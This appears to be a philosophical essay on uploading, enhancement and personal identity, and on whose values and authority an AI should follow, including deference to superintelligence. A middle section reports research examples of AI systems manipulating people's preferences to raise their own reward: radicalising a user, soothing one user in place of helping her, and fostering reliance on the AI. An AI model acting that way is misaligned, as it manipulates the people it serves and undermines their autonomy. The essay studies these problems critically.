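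Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious, in which case an upload would experience nothing. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes. It seems hard to believe that their experience would vanish when a single neuron was replaced. If it faded gradually instead, the person would still behave normally and insist that nothing had changed, so they would be drastically wrong about their own mind. Chalmers also finds this hard to believe, and concludes that their experience would most likely stay the same.

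A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original, just as a perfect twin would be. Suppose a scanner copied Dave yesterday without harming him, leaving a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, which suggests that DigiDave isn't. Destroying BioDave's brain wouldn't change DigiDave, so it is hard to see how it could turn him into Dave. This suggests that an upload that destroys the original brain kills Dave and leaves a digital twin.

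Suppose that robots replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with digital parts each month. He seems to survive the first month, and by the same reasoning he survives each later month until the hundredth, when his brain is entirely digital. If he can survive this over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over hours or minutes. It is then hard to say why replacing his whole brain at once should kill him.

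These arguments reach opposite conclusions, so one of them must be wrong. An optimist can say that in the first case Dave divides, like someone whose two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies, and survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. A pessimist can say that the robots kill Dave slowly, or that the half-replaced brains matter because they carry him from one stage to the next. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading on similar grounds, citing how a thing's earlier states directly cause its later ones. Schneider doubts that going slowly helps, since she thinks the same problems arise. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind.

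Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement relies on substitutes that work exactly like the original neurons, so it doesn't cover enhancements, which make the brain work differently. But he thinks a person could also survive a complete overhaul of their cognitive system if each stage were psychologically close enough to the one before. This describes the person with twenty upgrades, whose successive stages are closely connected even though the last has few direct psychological connections to the first.

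He also predicts that people will stop doubting gradual uploading once their friends and families have gone through it. They may well stop, but that would be little evidence that uploading preserves the person. If the substitutes were perfect, uploaded friends and relatives would say they felt like themselves whether or not they had survived, so their approval would be another case of self-ratification.

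Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reported by Chalmers, 38 per cent leaned towards saying that a person survives if a machine destroys them and builds an exact copy from new matter, while 31 per cent leaned towards saying that the person dies. Those who favoured a psychological theory of identity chose survival by 67 per cent to 22, and those who favoured a biological theory chose death by 70 per cent to 12. When David Bourget and Chalmers asked about uploading in a 2020 survey, 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent chose survival.

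Agar argued in 2011 that uploading is a bad bet for anyone with a good biological life ahead of them. Suppose uploading would make the rest of someone's life 20 per cent better if they survived it. If *p* is the probability that it kills them, the gamble is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1.2 > 1,

which means that *p* must be below about 17 per cent. A much larger benefit would justify a much larger risk, but Agar expects medicine to extend biological lives too, which would reduce the advantage of uploading. An AI that uploads volunteers to learn what they think of uploaded life is asking them to take this gamble for the sake of an answer.

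### What makes someone seem the same?

Parfit's account gives moral character no special place among the psychological links, but ordinary people seem to care about it most. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with Americans. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident, with effects that differed between versions of the story. Readers rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when he was unchanged, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

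In another experiment, 209 people judged how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. On average, they judged that losing a moral trait would change the person by 61 per cent, and losing a memory or a remembered skill by 39 per cent. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they thought moral traits were the most likely to move with it. Another 118 people were given pairs of traits and chose which might survive reincarnation, picking honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and intelligence in 38 per cent.

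The last experiment comes closest to testing enhancement. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting a friend after forty years apart and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. Ratings averaged 62 per cent for moral changes and 38 per cent for changes in basic cognition, such as being better at planning ahead.

People might judge real cases differently, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses and partners, about someone they knew with a brain disease. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The three diseases interfered about equally with daily life, but patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed as people and those with ALS the least.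 In a statistical model of the symptoms, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of seeming like a different person (standardized coefficient 0.73). Trouble with language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. The respondents were volunteers from online support groups, and the survey can't prove causes, but its results fit the experiments.

An enhancement that made people cleverer without affecting their moral character would therefore probably leave them recognizable to others, but one that made them kinder or fairer might not. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, moral improvement also disrupts people's sense that someone is the same person more than memory loss does. If people became morally better, as Yudkowsky hopes, some of their families might feel they had lost them.

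These judgments also depend on who is making them. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) report that people in different cultures think of the "true self" as morally good. Strohminger and Nichols note that whether people attribute a moral change to someone's true self depends on their own moral beliefs. Suppose an upload comes to think that everyone has a duty to leave biological life. Neighbours who agree may say he has finally become himself, while those who disagree may say he is gone. An AI that asked them whether he was still the same man would mainly learn what they thought of uploading.

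### One person, a thousand uploads

Suppose the authority consists of 100 people, who vote 60 to 40 against leaving biological life. One of the 40 people in favour then uploads and becomes a thousand copies. If each copy has a vote and nobody changes their mind, the result is now 1,039 to 60 in favour.

If the copies share a single vote, copying doesn't change which side has the majority. If they later disagree, with 700 for leaving and 300 against, they add 0.7 of a vote to one side and 0.3 to the other. This seems fair on the day of the copying but less fair fifty years later, when each copy has its own friends, work and memories and still has only a thousandth of a neighbour's vote. In a democracy, a couple's children each get a full vote when they grow up, but no couple can produce a thousand adults overnight who all share their opinions. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World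 with Digital Minds* (2021), discuss how this kind of copying would strain the rule of one person, one vote.

The AI could listen only to the biological original, unless the scan destroyed the brain. When both exist, Chalmers finds it natural to think that BioDave, the original, keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave, the upload, has some rights, but not the same ones. But if Dave has survived in both, it isn't clear why BioDave should have more of a say.

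Theories of identity don't settle how many votes a person and their copies should get. David Lewis, as Parfit describes his view, held that someone who will later divide is already two people who share their early life. On this view, a person who will become a thousand uploads is already a thousand people, but giving them a thousand votes in advance would be absurd. Parfit thinks that what matters in survival can hold between the original and every copy, even if no copy is identical to the original. This may comfort someone who is about to divide, since surviving in one copy takes nothing away from surviving in another, but giving one copy a larger say leaves everyone else with a smaller one.

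The AI might merge the copies back together before asking their opinion. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, Parfit did not think such a fusion had to count as death, especially with a suitable partner, although parts of each mind would disappear. But if the copies disagreed, whoever merged them would have to decide which opinion to keep.

Copies of an uploaded person may be more useful as evidence than as voters. Their agreement means little because they started with the same mind, but if they disagreed after living different lives, that would reveal the unpredictability that Yudkowsky calls "spread".

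### Authority by descent

Being the same person is neither enough for authority nor always necessary for it. On DeGrazia's view, a man in a permanent coma is still the same person, but he can't decide anything. And a friend whom a patient appoints to make medical decisions has the authority to make them without being the patient.

An enhanced person might speak for the original, whether or not they are the same person, because they developed from the original and have the original's permission. This would let the AI avoid questions about identity that may have no answer. Parfit thinks that being destroyed and replaced by an exact replica is about as good as ordinary survival, whatever we say about identity. But his claim is about what people have reason to care about in their own future. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, disputes Parfit's further claim that this should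 change our moral theory, and we should be similarly cautious about drawing conclusions about authority from it. A woman may have good reason to care what happens to her uploaded successor, but this doesn't give her neighbours a reason to accept the successor's verdict.

Descent alone is also too weak a test. A brainwashed prisoner has developed from the man who entered the cell, and may still remember his childhood and love his family. The original person would at least have to understand and want the change, which is not the case in brainwashing. They would also have to agree beforehand that the resulting person should speak for them, just as the patient chooses the friend.

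This suggests an answer to the problem of the thousand uploads. People can't pass on more authority than they have, so someone with one vote can leave only that vote for all their copies to share, and can decide before the copying how to divide it. After fifty years of separate life, each copy may deserve a full vote as a person in their own right. But that would be a new claim, like an immigrant's claim to citizenship, and the rest of the group would have to decide whether to grant it. If copies automatically got full votes, an AI that chose whom to copy could control the outcome of the vote.

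However, people give advance permission based on the values they hold at the time. If the enhancement changes those values, the successor may use the inherited vote against what the original person cared about.

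## If enhancement changes someone's values, which self should the AI serve?

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who fears that his later self will betray his ideals. He will inherit vast estates in several years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self.

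In middle age the husband loses his ideals and asks his wife for the consent she promised to withhold. Ordinarily, a person of sound mind can release someone else from a promise. A smoker who begs a friend for the cigarettes he told the friend to withhold is an exception, because addiction clouds his judgment. The husband has no such impairment. Parfit thinks the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and he is no longer there to release her. In the same way, a promise to help a friend's children still binds after the friend dies.

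An AI in the wife's place would have a harder decision, because it may have caused the change that she only watched. An enhanced man who asks the AI to disregard its promise may also understand the matter far better than he did when he asked for the promise, whereas her husband had become a cynic.

Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit's own principles count against the wife keeping her promise. Parfit holds that people can bind only their present selves by a promise, but the land will belong to the later self, so the young man is giving away someone else's property. The wife has also lived through those twenty years, and may have become a later self who isn't bound by the promise. And the husband has kept many of his memories and traits, so he should keep some of his right to release her. An AI could avoid the objection about the wife changing by keeping its commitments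 unchanged for as long as it runs. The objection about property is more serious, because if the AI holds an enhanced man to his old wishes, the enhanced man has to live with the result.

Parfit mentions another kind of promise: "I shall help you, and all your later selves." An AI that made this promise would still have someone to serve after enhancement changed the person's values, but it would have to choose between the earlier and later selves when they disagreed.

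### Instructions for a less capable self

Doctors already face disagreements between a patient's past and present wishes. An advance directive is instructions about medical care that a patient leaves in case they lose the ability to decide. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, recount the case of Margo, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia and spends hours happily looking at the same magazines. Years earlier, she made clear that she didn't want anyone to prolong her life in that condition. If she catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to withhold the antibiotics that would easily cure her.

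Dworkin sides with the earlier Margo. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, he separates people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical" interests in having what they value come about. A sailor may want someone to preserve his beautiful wooden boat, and it makes sense to do this for his sake even after he dies. Likewise, Margo's wish to avoid what she considered an indignity remains hers, though she no longer understands it. She also formed that wish when she could still run her life by her own convictions.

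Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replies that doctors can't change the past and should do what is best for the patient in front of them. In her slides, *Advance Care Planning*, she warns of discrimination against the later self and of people's limited ability to predict what life with dementia will be like. Unenhanced people are probably even worse at predicting what it will be like to have a mind more powerful than any they have met.

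Dworkin's strongest reason for giving the earlier Margo authority is that she was more capable than the later one. The comparison with dementia fails here because enhancement makes the later self more capable. An advance directive also takes effect only when the patient can no longer decide, and an enhanced person can still decide. Under medical ethics, she could therefore revoke her old instructions.

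That doesn't give the later self authority over the earlier one in return. Dworkin's test is a threshold, and anyone who can act on their own convictions meets it. Both selves do, and exceeding the threshold by more doesn't give either self more authority. Doctors also don't cause dementia to find out what people with dementia want, so they don't need a rule about when they may create the later self.

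The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* defends the earlier self for a different reason: a person's life is a whole that extends over many years, and looking only at its present quality ignores most of it. The argument applies to enhancement too, though it favours giving each self some say rather than the earlier one control.

### Choosing to become someone else

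The philosopher L. A. Paul made the problem well known in 2014 with her account of transformative experience. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) explains that such an experience teaches someone what something new is like, which they couldn't have known beforehand, and also changes something central to who they are, such as their values. Tasting durian for the first time normally teaches someone what it is like without changing who they are. Having a child can do both, and uploading presumably would too.

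According to the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their likelihood. Paul argues that the theory fails for transformative choices, because you can't judge how good a result will be if you can't know what it is like, and because the theory has no rule for whether to use your current values or your later ones.

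Richard Pettigrew worked on this problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of them all and will soon hand that power to a successor. It owes future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, and it may owe past selves some weight if they made sacrifices for it. Leaving past selves aside, the value of an outcome is

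V = (1 − w) × (present self's score) + w × (future self's score),

where w is the weight of the future self. Pettigrew admits that these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room" in choosing the weights. A person can settle them privately when deciding about adoption, but an AI that settled them for someone else could settle the decision too.

### An AI that can change its own scores

Designers usually train an AI to maximize a reward function, which scores what the AI does, and they assume that this function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of functions,

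R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the situation, a is the AI's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind. The action can change θ as well as the situation, so the AI can affect the scores it gets later.

In their simplest example, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. Once he believes them, he gives 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. Suppose the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Over three steps, converting him earns

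−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

and leaving him alone earns only 30. The AI does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, although he begins by hating the idea.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same scores. When Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might let it nudge Diana, and the two cases can't be distinguished by their scores alone.

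Limiting how far ahead the AI plans helps in Bob's case, because over two steps converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. But some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded immediately. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) finds a similar threshold for an AI that only gives advice and earns a reward when the person approves. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy includes making the person more reliant on it when sessions last sixteen rounds, but never when they last fifteen. An AI meant to look after humanity for centuries would plan much further ahead than that.

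### One decision under three rules

Suppose an AI could enhance a woman called Ruth in a way that would change her values. It asks her to score her future with and without the enhancement, and predicts how her enhanced self would score both futures.

| | Unenhanced future | Enhanced future |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 6 | 2 |
| Ruth after enhancement | 3 | 9 |

If the AI serves her initial self, it compares 6 with 2 and leaves her as she is.

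If the AI serves Ruth's final self, it chooses the future that she will rate highest at the end. She would rate her future a 6 if she stayed as she is and a 9 if she were enhanced, so the AI enhances her against her wishes, and she is grateful afterwards.

If the AI makes only changes that both selves accept, it leaves Ruth alone, because by her present self's ratings she would go from 6 to 2. Serving her initial self gives the same result here, but the two rules can differ. If the present Ruth rated the enhanced future 7 and her enhanced self would rate it 1, an AI serving her initial self would enhance her, but an AI that needed both selves to accept would not.

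Pettigrew's weighted sum gives the enhanced future a value of 2 + 7w. The unenhanced future stays at 6, since it contains no enhanced Ruth, so the AI should enhance her only if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, it would not enhance her. But perhaps the enhanced Ruth's values should also count in assessing the unenhanced future, even though she would never exist in it. Including them can change the decision. With equal weights, the unenhanced future would then be worth 4.5 and the enhanced one 5.5, so the AI would enhance her.

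### Is a 9 from one self more than a 6 from another?

An AI that serves the final self has to assume that the enhanced Ruth's 9 is more than the present Ruth's 6. That comparison may be meaningless. If the present Ruth had used a scale from 0 to 20, she would have given the two futures 12 and 4. Her preferences would be the same, but the AI would now compare 12 with 9 and leave her alone.

Pettigrew uses gambles to give the numbers a meaning. Suppose each self gives 10 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The present Ruth's 6 then means she would be as happy with the unenhanced future as with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The enhanced Ruth's 9 means the same, but with a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome. This fixes the scale for each self, but it doesn't show that the best outcome is equally good for both. The enhanced Ruth may know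 of joys that her present self can't imagine, or she may be easier to please.

Randell objects that choices between gambles and sure things can misrepresent even a single self's values. Mountaineers value a climb partly for its danger, so their choices between gambles and sure things don't accurately show what the climb is worth to them. Randell thinks some transformative choices are similar, because the risk of becoming someone else is part of what makes them worthwhile.

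The enhanced Ruth would remember both lives, but she would be using her own values to translate one scale into the other, and the question is whether those values should count. Both selves would also have a reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues imagine the original Bob lowering his score for conversion until it outweighs any score his converted self could give. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

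Adding up scores from different selves can lead an AI to do what none of them wants. In another of their examples, both of a person's selves would rather the AI didn't influence them. But the influenced self gives everything higher scores, so the AI keeps influencing the person to raise the total.

Serving the initial self or requiring both selves to accept avoids these problems, because the AI compares only scores that the same self gave. Serving the final self or using Pettigrew's weights requires comparing scores from different selves.

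### Frozen values

An AI that serves the initial self may never let that person's values improve. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he starts to doubt them it will try to restore his belief. Asking him for his preferences again every year might not help, because the AI would have kept them from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how AI assistants that adapt to each user also treat that user's current preferences as a fixed target.

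Serving the initial self doesn't always preserve that self, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI keeps him writing anyway, because it serves the earlier Derek, who wanted to be a poet. The Russian's wife risks treating her husband in a similar way.

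### Selves that are easy to please

If the AI serves the final self, it has a reason to make that self easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant discovers that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. Her earlier self would be horrified, but an AI that serves only the final self gives that objection no weight.

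Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that nudging people towards a choice is legitimate if they afterwards judge themselves better off. Alice passes this test of self-ratification. Pettigrew's stricter condition is that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

An AI that serves many people may also have a reason to make them more alike. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem in an earlier model of collective choice, where the best policy may start with actions everybody dislikes if they lead people to agree later. An AI that acts only where people's wishes agree, as in CEV, could have the same motive if it counted wishes it had produced.

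### Paralysis

Carroll and colleagues propose a version of the rule that both selves must accept a plan, in which the AI may follow the plan only if every self thinks it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. For example, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst result, so the AI may encourage either career. The rule doesn't allow the AI to act in Bob's or Derek's case.

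The rule becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful, because it counts every self the AI could bring about, including those it does not intend to create. A superintelligence could presumably produce a Ruth who hated all forms of help, and that Ruth would have a veto over everything even if she never existed. The AI could avoid this by consulting only the present self and the one that would actually result, but it could then lead Ruth, like Joe, through small approved steps to an outcome she would have refused.

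If Ruth is dying and only uploading can save her, respecting her refusal means letting her die. In less urgent cases, though, paralysis seems the most tolerable of the three outcomes. The AI can ask Ruth again next year, but after a mistaken enhancement there may be nobody left who wants to reverse it. This is a good reason to require the present self's agreement to any irreversible change, just as one might give a veto to people who remain unenhanced.

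### How the change came about

Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as serving a "privileged" self, whose evaluations count regardless of what the actual person values before or after the change. Serving that self may still mean turning the actual person into someone quite different from it.

Giving priority to a better-informed Ruth would correct any factual mistakes behind her 2. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this doesn't deal with genuine changes of value, where someone's informed preferences change.

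Later work has shifted from which self to serve to how people come to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI should follow people's earlier moral preferences, their later ones or some combination, and concludes that deciding requires understanding why they changed. Later answers deserve more trust if people have thought them through, but less if they have stopped considering some of the information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. Ruth's scores would be the same whether she came to value the enhanced life by following an argument or because the AI had adjusted her tastes.

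## If better judgment confers authority, why not defer to the AI itself?

Suppose Ruth accepts the enhancement, and everyone agrees that she is still Ruth and judges better than before. The AI might prefer her new verdict to her old one for that reason, but its own judgment is better still. If better judgment confers authority, the AI should act on its own opinion and stop consulting her. If authority comes from something else, such as having to live with the result, Ruth already had it, and it is unclear why the AI should enhance her before asking.

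Some invented numbers show what deference would cost. On yes-or-no questions, say the original Ruth is right 60 per cent of the time, the enhanced Ruth 80 per cent and the AI 95 per cent. If the enhanced Ruth and the AI make their mistakes independently, the share of questions on which they disagree is

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23.

Over 100 questions, deferring to the enhanced Ruth prevents four of the AI's mistakes and causes 19 new ones. Deferring to the original Ruth would prevent three and cause 38. On these figures, enhancement reduces the net increase in mistakes from 35 to 15, but the AI still makes fewer mistakes if it doesn't defer.

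### Letting the AI count the votes

Bostrom accepts much of this. In *Superintelligence*, he proposes a principle of epistemic deference, that people should defer to a future superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs are probably more likely than theirs to be true on most topics. He applies this to values too, since people may be confused about what they want or what is right. But he uses the principle to argue for having the AI work out what its goals should be, and it can still do that by investigating what humans would want.

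Even an AI that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to ask people what they think. If several judges make their mistakes independently, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate way to combine their answers is a vote in which each judge has the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is how often that judge is right. The enhanced Ruth then counts for about 3.4 ordinary people and the AI for about 7.3, so eight ordinary people who agreed would outweigh it. A simple majority of 101 ordinary people would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that varied people deliberating together can outperform individual experts, though Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that this may not hold against a mind unlike any human one.

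In practice people share biases and read the same news, so their mistakes are not independent. Enhancement could make this worse. If the AI gave all 101 people the same implant, and each was then right 80 per cent of the time but they all made the same mistakes, the majority would also be right 80 per cent of the time. That would make the group less accurate than before, even though every member had improved. An AI seeking good evidence would vary the enhancements or leave some people without any. It would still use their answers as a doctor uses a patient's description of the symptoms, and form the final opinion itself.

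### Accurate about what?

The figures are based on the assumption that every question has a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. One way out of the dilemma is to deny that this is true of values. If humans are the source of those values, enhancement gives Ruth better access to something the AI can only report.

But being the source doesn't make Ruth the best reporter. Lonnie-Plus knew better than Lonnie what would suit Lonnie's stomach, and an AI might likewise predict what Ruth would want on reflection better than she could, even after her enhancement. The AI would still be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Ruth, even though the question would be about her.

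Some verdicts, however, are choices rather than reports of existing facts. A surgeon who is 95 per cent sure that Ruth would agree to an operation does not have her consent, because consent is something she gives, not a fact the surgeon can discover beforehand. If leaving biological life is partly a choice of this kind, there is no right answer for the AI to find until people have chosen. The AI would then help by informing people, as a doctor informs a patient before an operation, and Yudkowsky's plan to replace predictions with direct votes would make good sense.

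Moral realists, who think some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone believes, can't rely on this answer alone. In an essay on truth and democracy, the political philosopher David Estlund writes that if some people know what everyone ought to do, that is a strong reason to give them the power to make it happen. A realist with good grounds for trusting the 95 per cent should believe the AI over Ruth about what is right, and needs a separate reason for letting Ruth decide. Estlund allows that there may be one, since expertise isn't the only thing that matters morally. One of the moral truths may be that people should govern themselves, and an AI that knew all the moral truths would then know that it shouldn't rule.

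Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, which makes it easier to explain why rule by moral experts seems absurd. But without such truths, the enhanced Ruth's 80 per cent loses most of its meaning. She may know more facts and contradict herself less, though otherwise her judgments are only different, not better. An anti-realist should therefore limit enhancement to what Ruth counts as an improvement by her present standards, and treat anything further as a change in her values. A realist has less reason for that limit, because an enhancement that Ruth would now reject might bring her closer to the truth.

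### Authority as a service

Even if the AI knows best, it may not be entitled to decide. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgment. For example, a hiker lost in fog who wants to get home alive does better by obeying a guide. By this test alone, the enhanced Ruth has authority over her unenhanced neighbours, and the AI has authority over all of them.

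Raz doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, but he does require that they be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* examines and criticizes this condition. People can check an AI's record on bridges by seeing whether the bridges stand. Nobody can check its answers on whether humanity should leave biological life in the same way, and a good record on bridges is poor evidence that those answers are right. Enhancement might help people assess the answers, but if the answers held up, that would strengthen the AI's claim to authority rather than Ruth's.

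Other objections to rule by experts depend on the limits of human experts. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert has no authority over people who cannot identify the expert's instructions any more reliably than the reasons behind them. He adds that citizens with different views may have reason to trust different experts, in which case no expert would have authority over everyone. Fabienne Peter observes in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often involve complex issues on which nobody has robust expertise. A superintelligence could give very clear instructions, earn nearly everyone's trust and supply the missing expertise, and these objections might then no longer apply.

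Another of Raz's conditions for authority is harder for a capable AI to meet. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* stresses that doing better by following orders is not enough. On the matter in question, getting the answer right must also matter more than deciding for oneself. A mother might choose a better husband for her daughter than the daughter would and still have no authority to choose. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, drawing on Aristotle, give a related reason for people to keep making their own decisions. Judging well is a skill that needs practice, and exercising it is part of a good human life, so people who handed over their decisions would lose something even if every decision improved.

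AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about which decisions people should keep. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

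Raz's condition supports such a distinction, but it doesn't settle where an AI built to defer should draw the line. Ruth is plainly entitled to decide whether to upload herself, but not whether everyone should leave biological life, because no individual can decide that without deciding it for others. In the second case, the condition could protect a people's right to govern itself, and Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's main test fails to capture what makes a democracy legitimate. People usually think that the winner of a fair election may govern even if the loser would have governed better.

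### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund's objection goes further than Raz's conditions. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He raises the same objection in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) to the proposal that economists should get more votes because they know more about policy. Even supposing they do know more, he argues, "I'm right about what the law should be" does not imply "I should rule" without a further premise.

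Estlund is prepared to accept that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable. Lunatics' objections don't count, but if some reasonable citizens could doubt that the economists know best, the economists have no right to rule on that basis, even if the doubters are wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan's reply has some force when one side is right 95 per cent of the time. A democrat can answer that equal votes put nobody in charge of anybody else, so they need less justification than one party's claim to rule.

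If Estlund is right, the AI's 95 per cent accuracy doesn't give it authority, and the enhanced Ruth's 80 per cent doesn't give her authority over her neighbours. This suggests a way out of the dilemma, because having a say is different from using it well. Schools teach future voters without giving the best pupils extra votes. Similarly, the AI can enhance Ruth because the decision is partly hers and she wants to make it well, not because enhancement would entitle her to make it.

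The AI can't make enhancement a condition of being heard. That would be the expert/boss fallacy, because it would treat enhanced people's better judgment as authority over everyone else. If Ruth's neighbour refuses every drug and implant, his vote still counts as much as hers, and the AI has to accept more mistakes as a result.

Enhancement also raises a problem for Estlund's own test. An AI could alter people until none of them doubted its expertise. It would then have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls de facto authority, which people obey because they believe it has the right to rule. Whether it had that right would depend on whether it had answered people's doubts or just altered them so that they stopped doubting.

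### Clever enough to object

Another reason to enhance people who will never judge as well as the AI is to help them understand and contest its decisions. Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. John Rawls requires that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the use of political power. Philip Pettit holds that you are free only if no one has the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, so even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions.

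Rost assesses an imagined superintelligent authority on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, whether humans can correct it, non-domination, limited scope, and resilience. Rost finds structural failures in four of them. Better institutions might limit the authority's scope and make the arrangement resilient. But Rost sees no such remedy for reasoning that citizens can't follow or for a permanent gap in ability, and thinks these problems call for new theory. Ordinary safeguards would also tend to fail together, because they all rely on people being able to see what the authority is doing.

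Rost's argument treats human ability as fixed. If the AI could raise it, people might follow the AI's reasons well enough to notice a bad one and overrule the AI. They would not have to outperform it, just as an auditor doesn't have to be better than the managers at running the company. Limiting the AI's capability could also narrow the gap. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

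This is a better reason for enhancement than accuracy, because it explains why Ruth's improvement matters even though the AI remains ahead of her. But it works for everyone only if everyone can follow the reasons. If the AI enhances only a few people, the others have to trust those few, and the problem of comparability reappears among humans.

### Enhanced people and their neighbours

Daniel Wikler asked in 2009 whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Robin Hanson's blog post *Future Incompetence* quotes his argument at length. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but not in a city, because the majority arranges city life to suit itself. Other people then supervise them and restrict their rights for their own protection. If an enhanced majority built a society to suit enhanced minds, today's ordinary adults might be unable to manage.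 Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away these adults' rights and answers, "In a word: yes." He wonders whether this seems wrong to us only because we would be the ones losing our rights.

In the earlier figures, enhancement halves a person's mistakes, from 40 in 100 to 20. The AI makes five, a quarter as many as the enhanced person. So if enhanced people claimed authority over their unenhanced neighbours because they make fewer mistakes, they would have to grant the AI an even stronger claim to authority over themselves.

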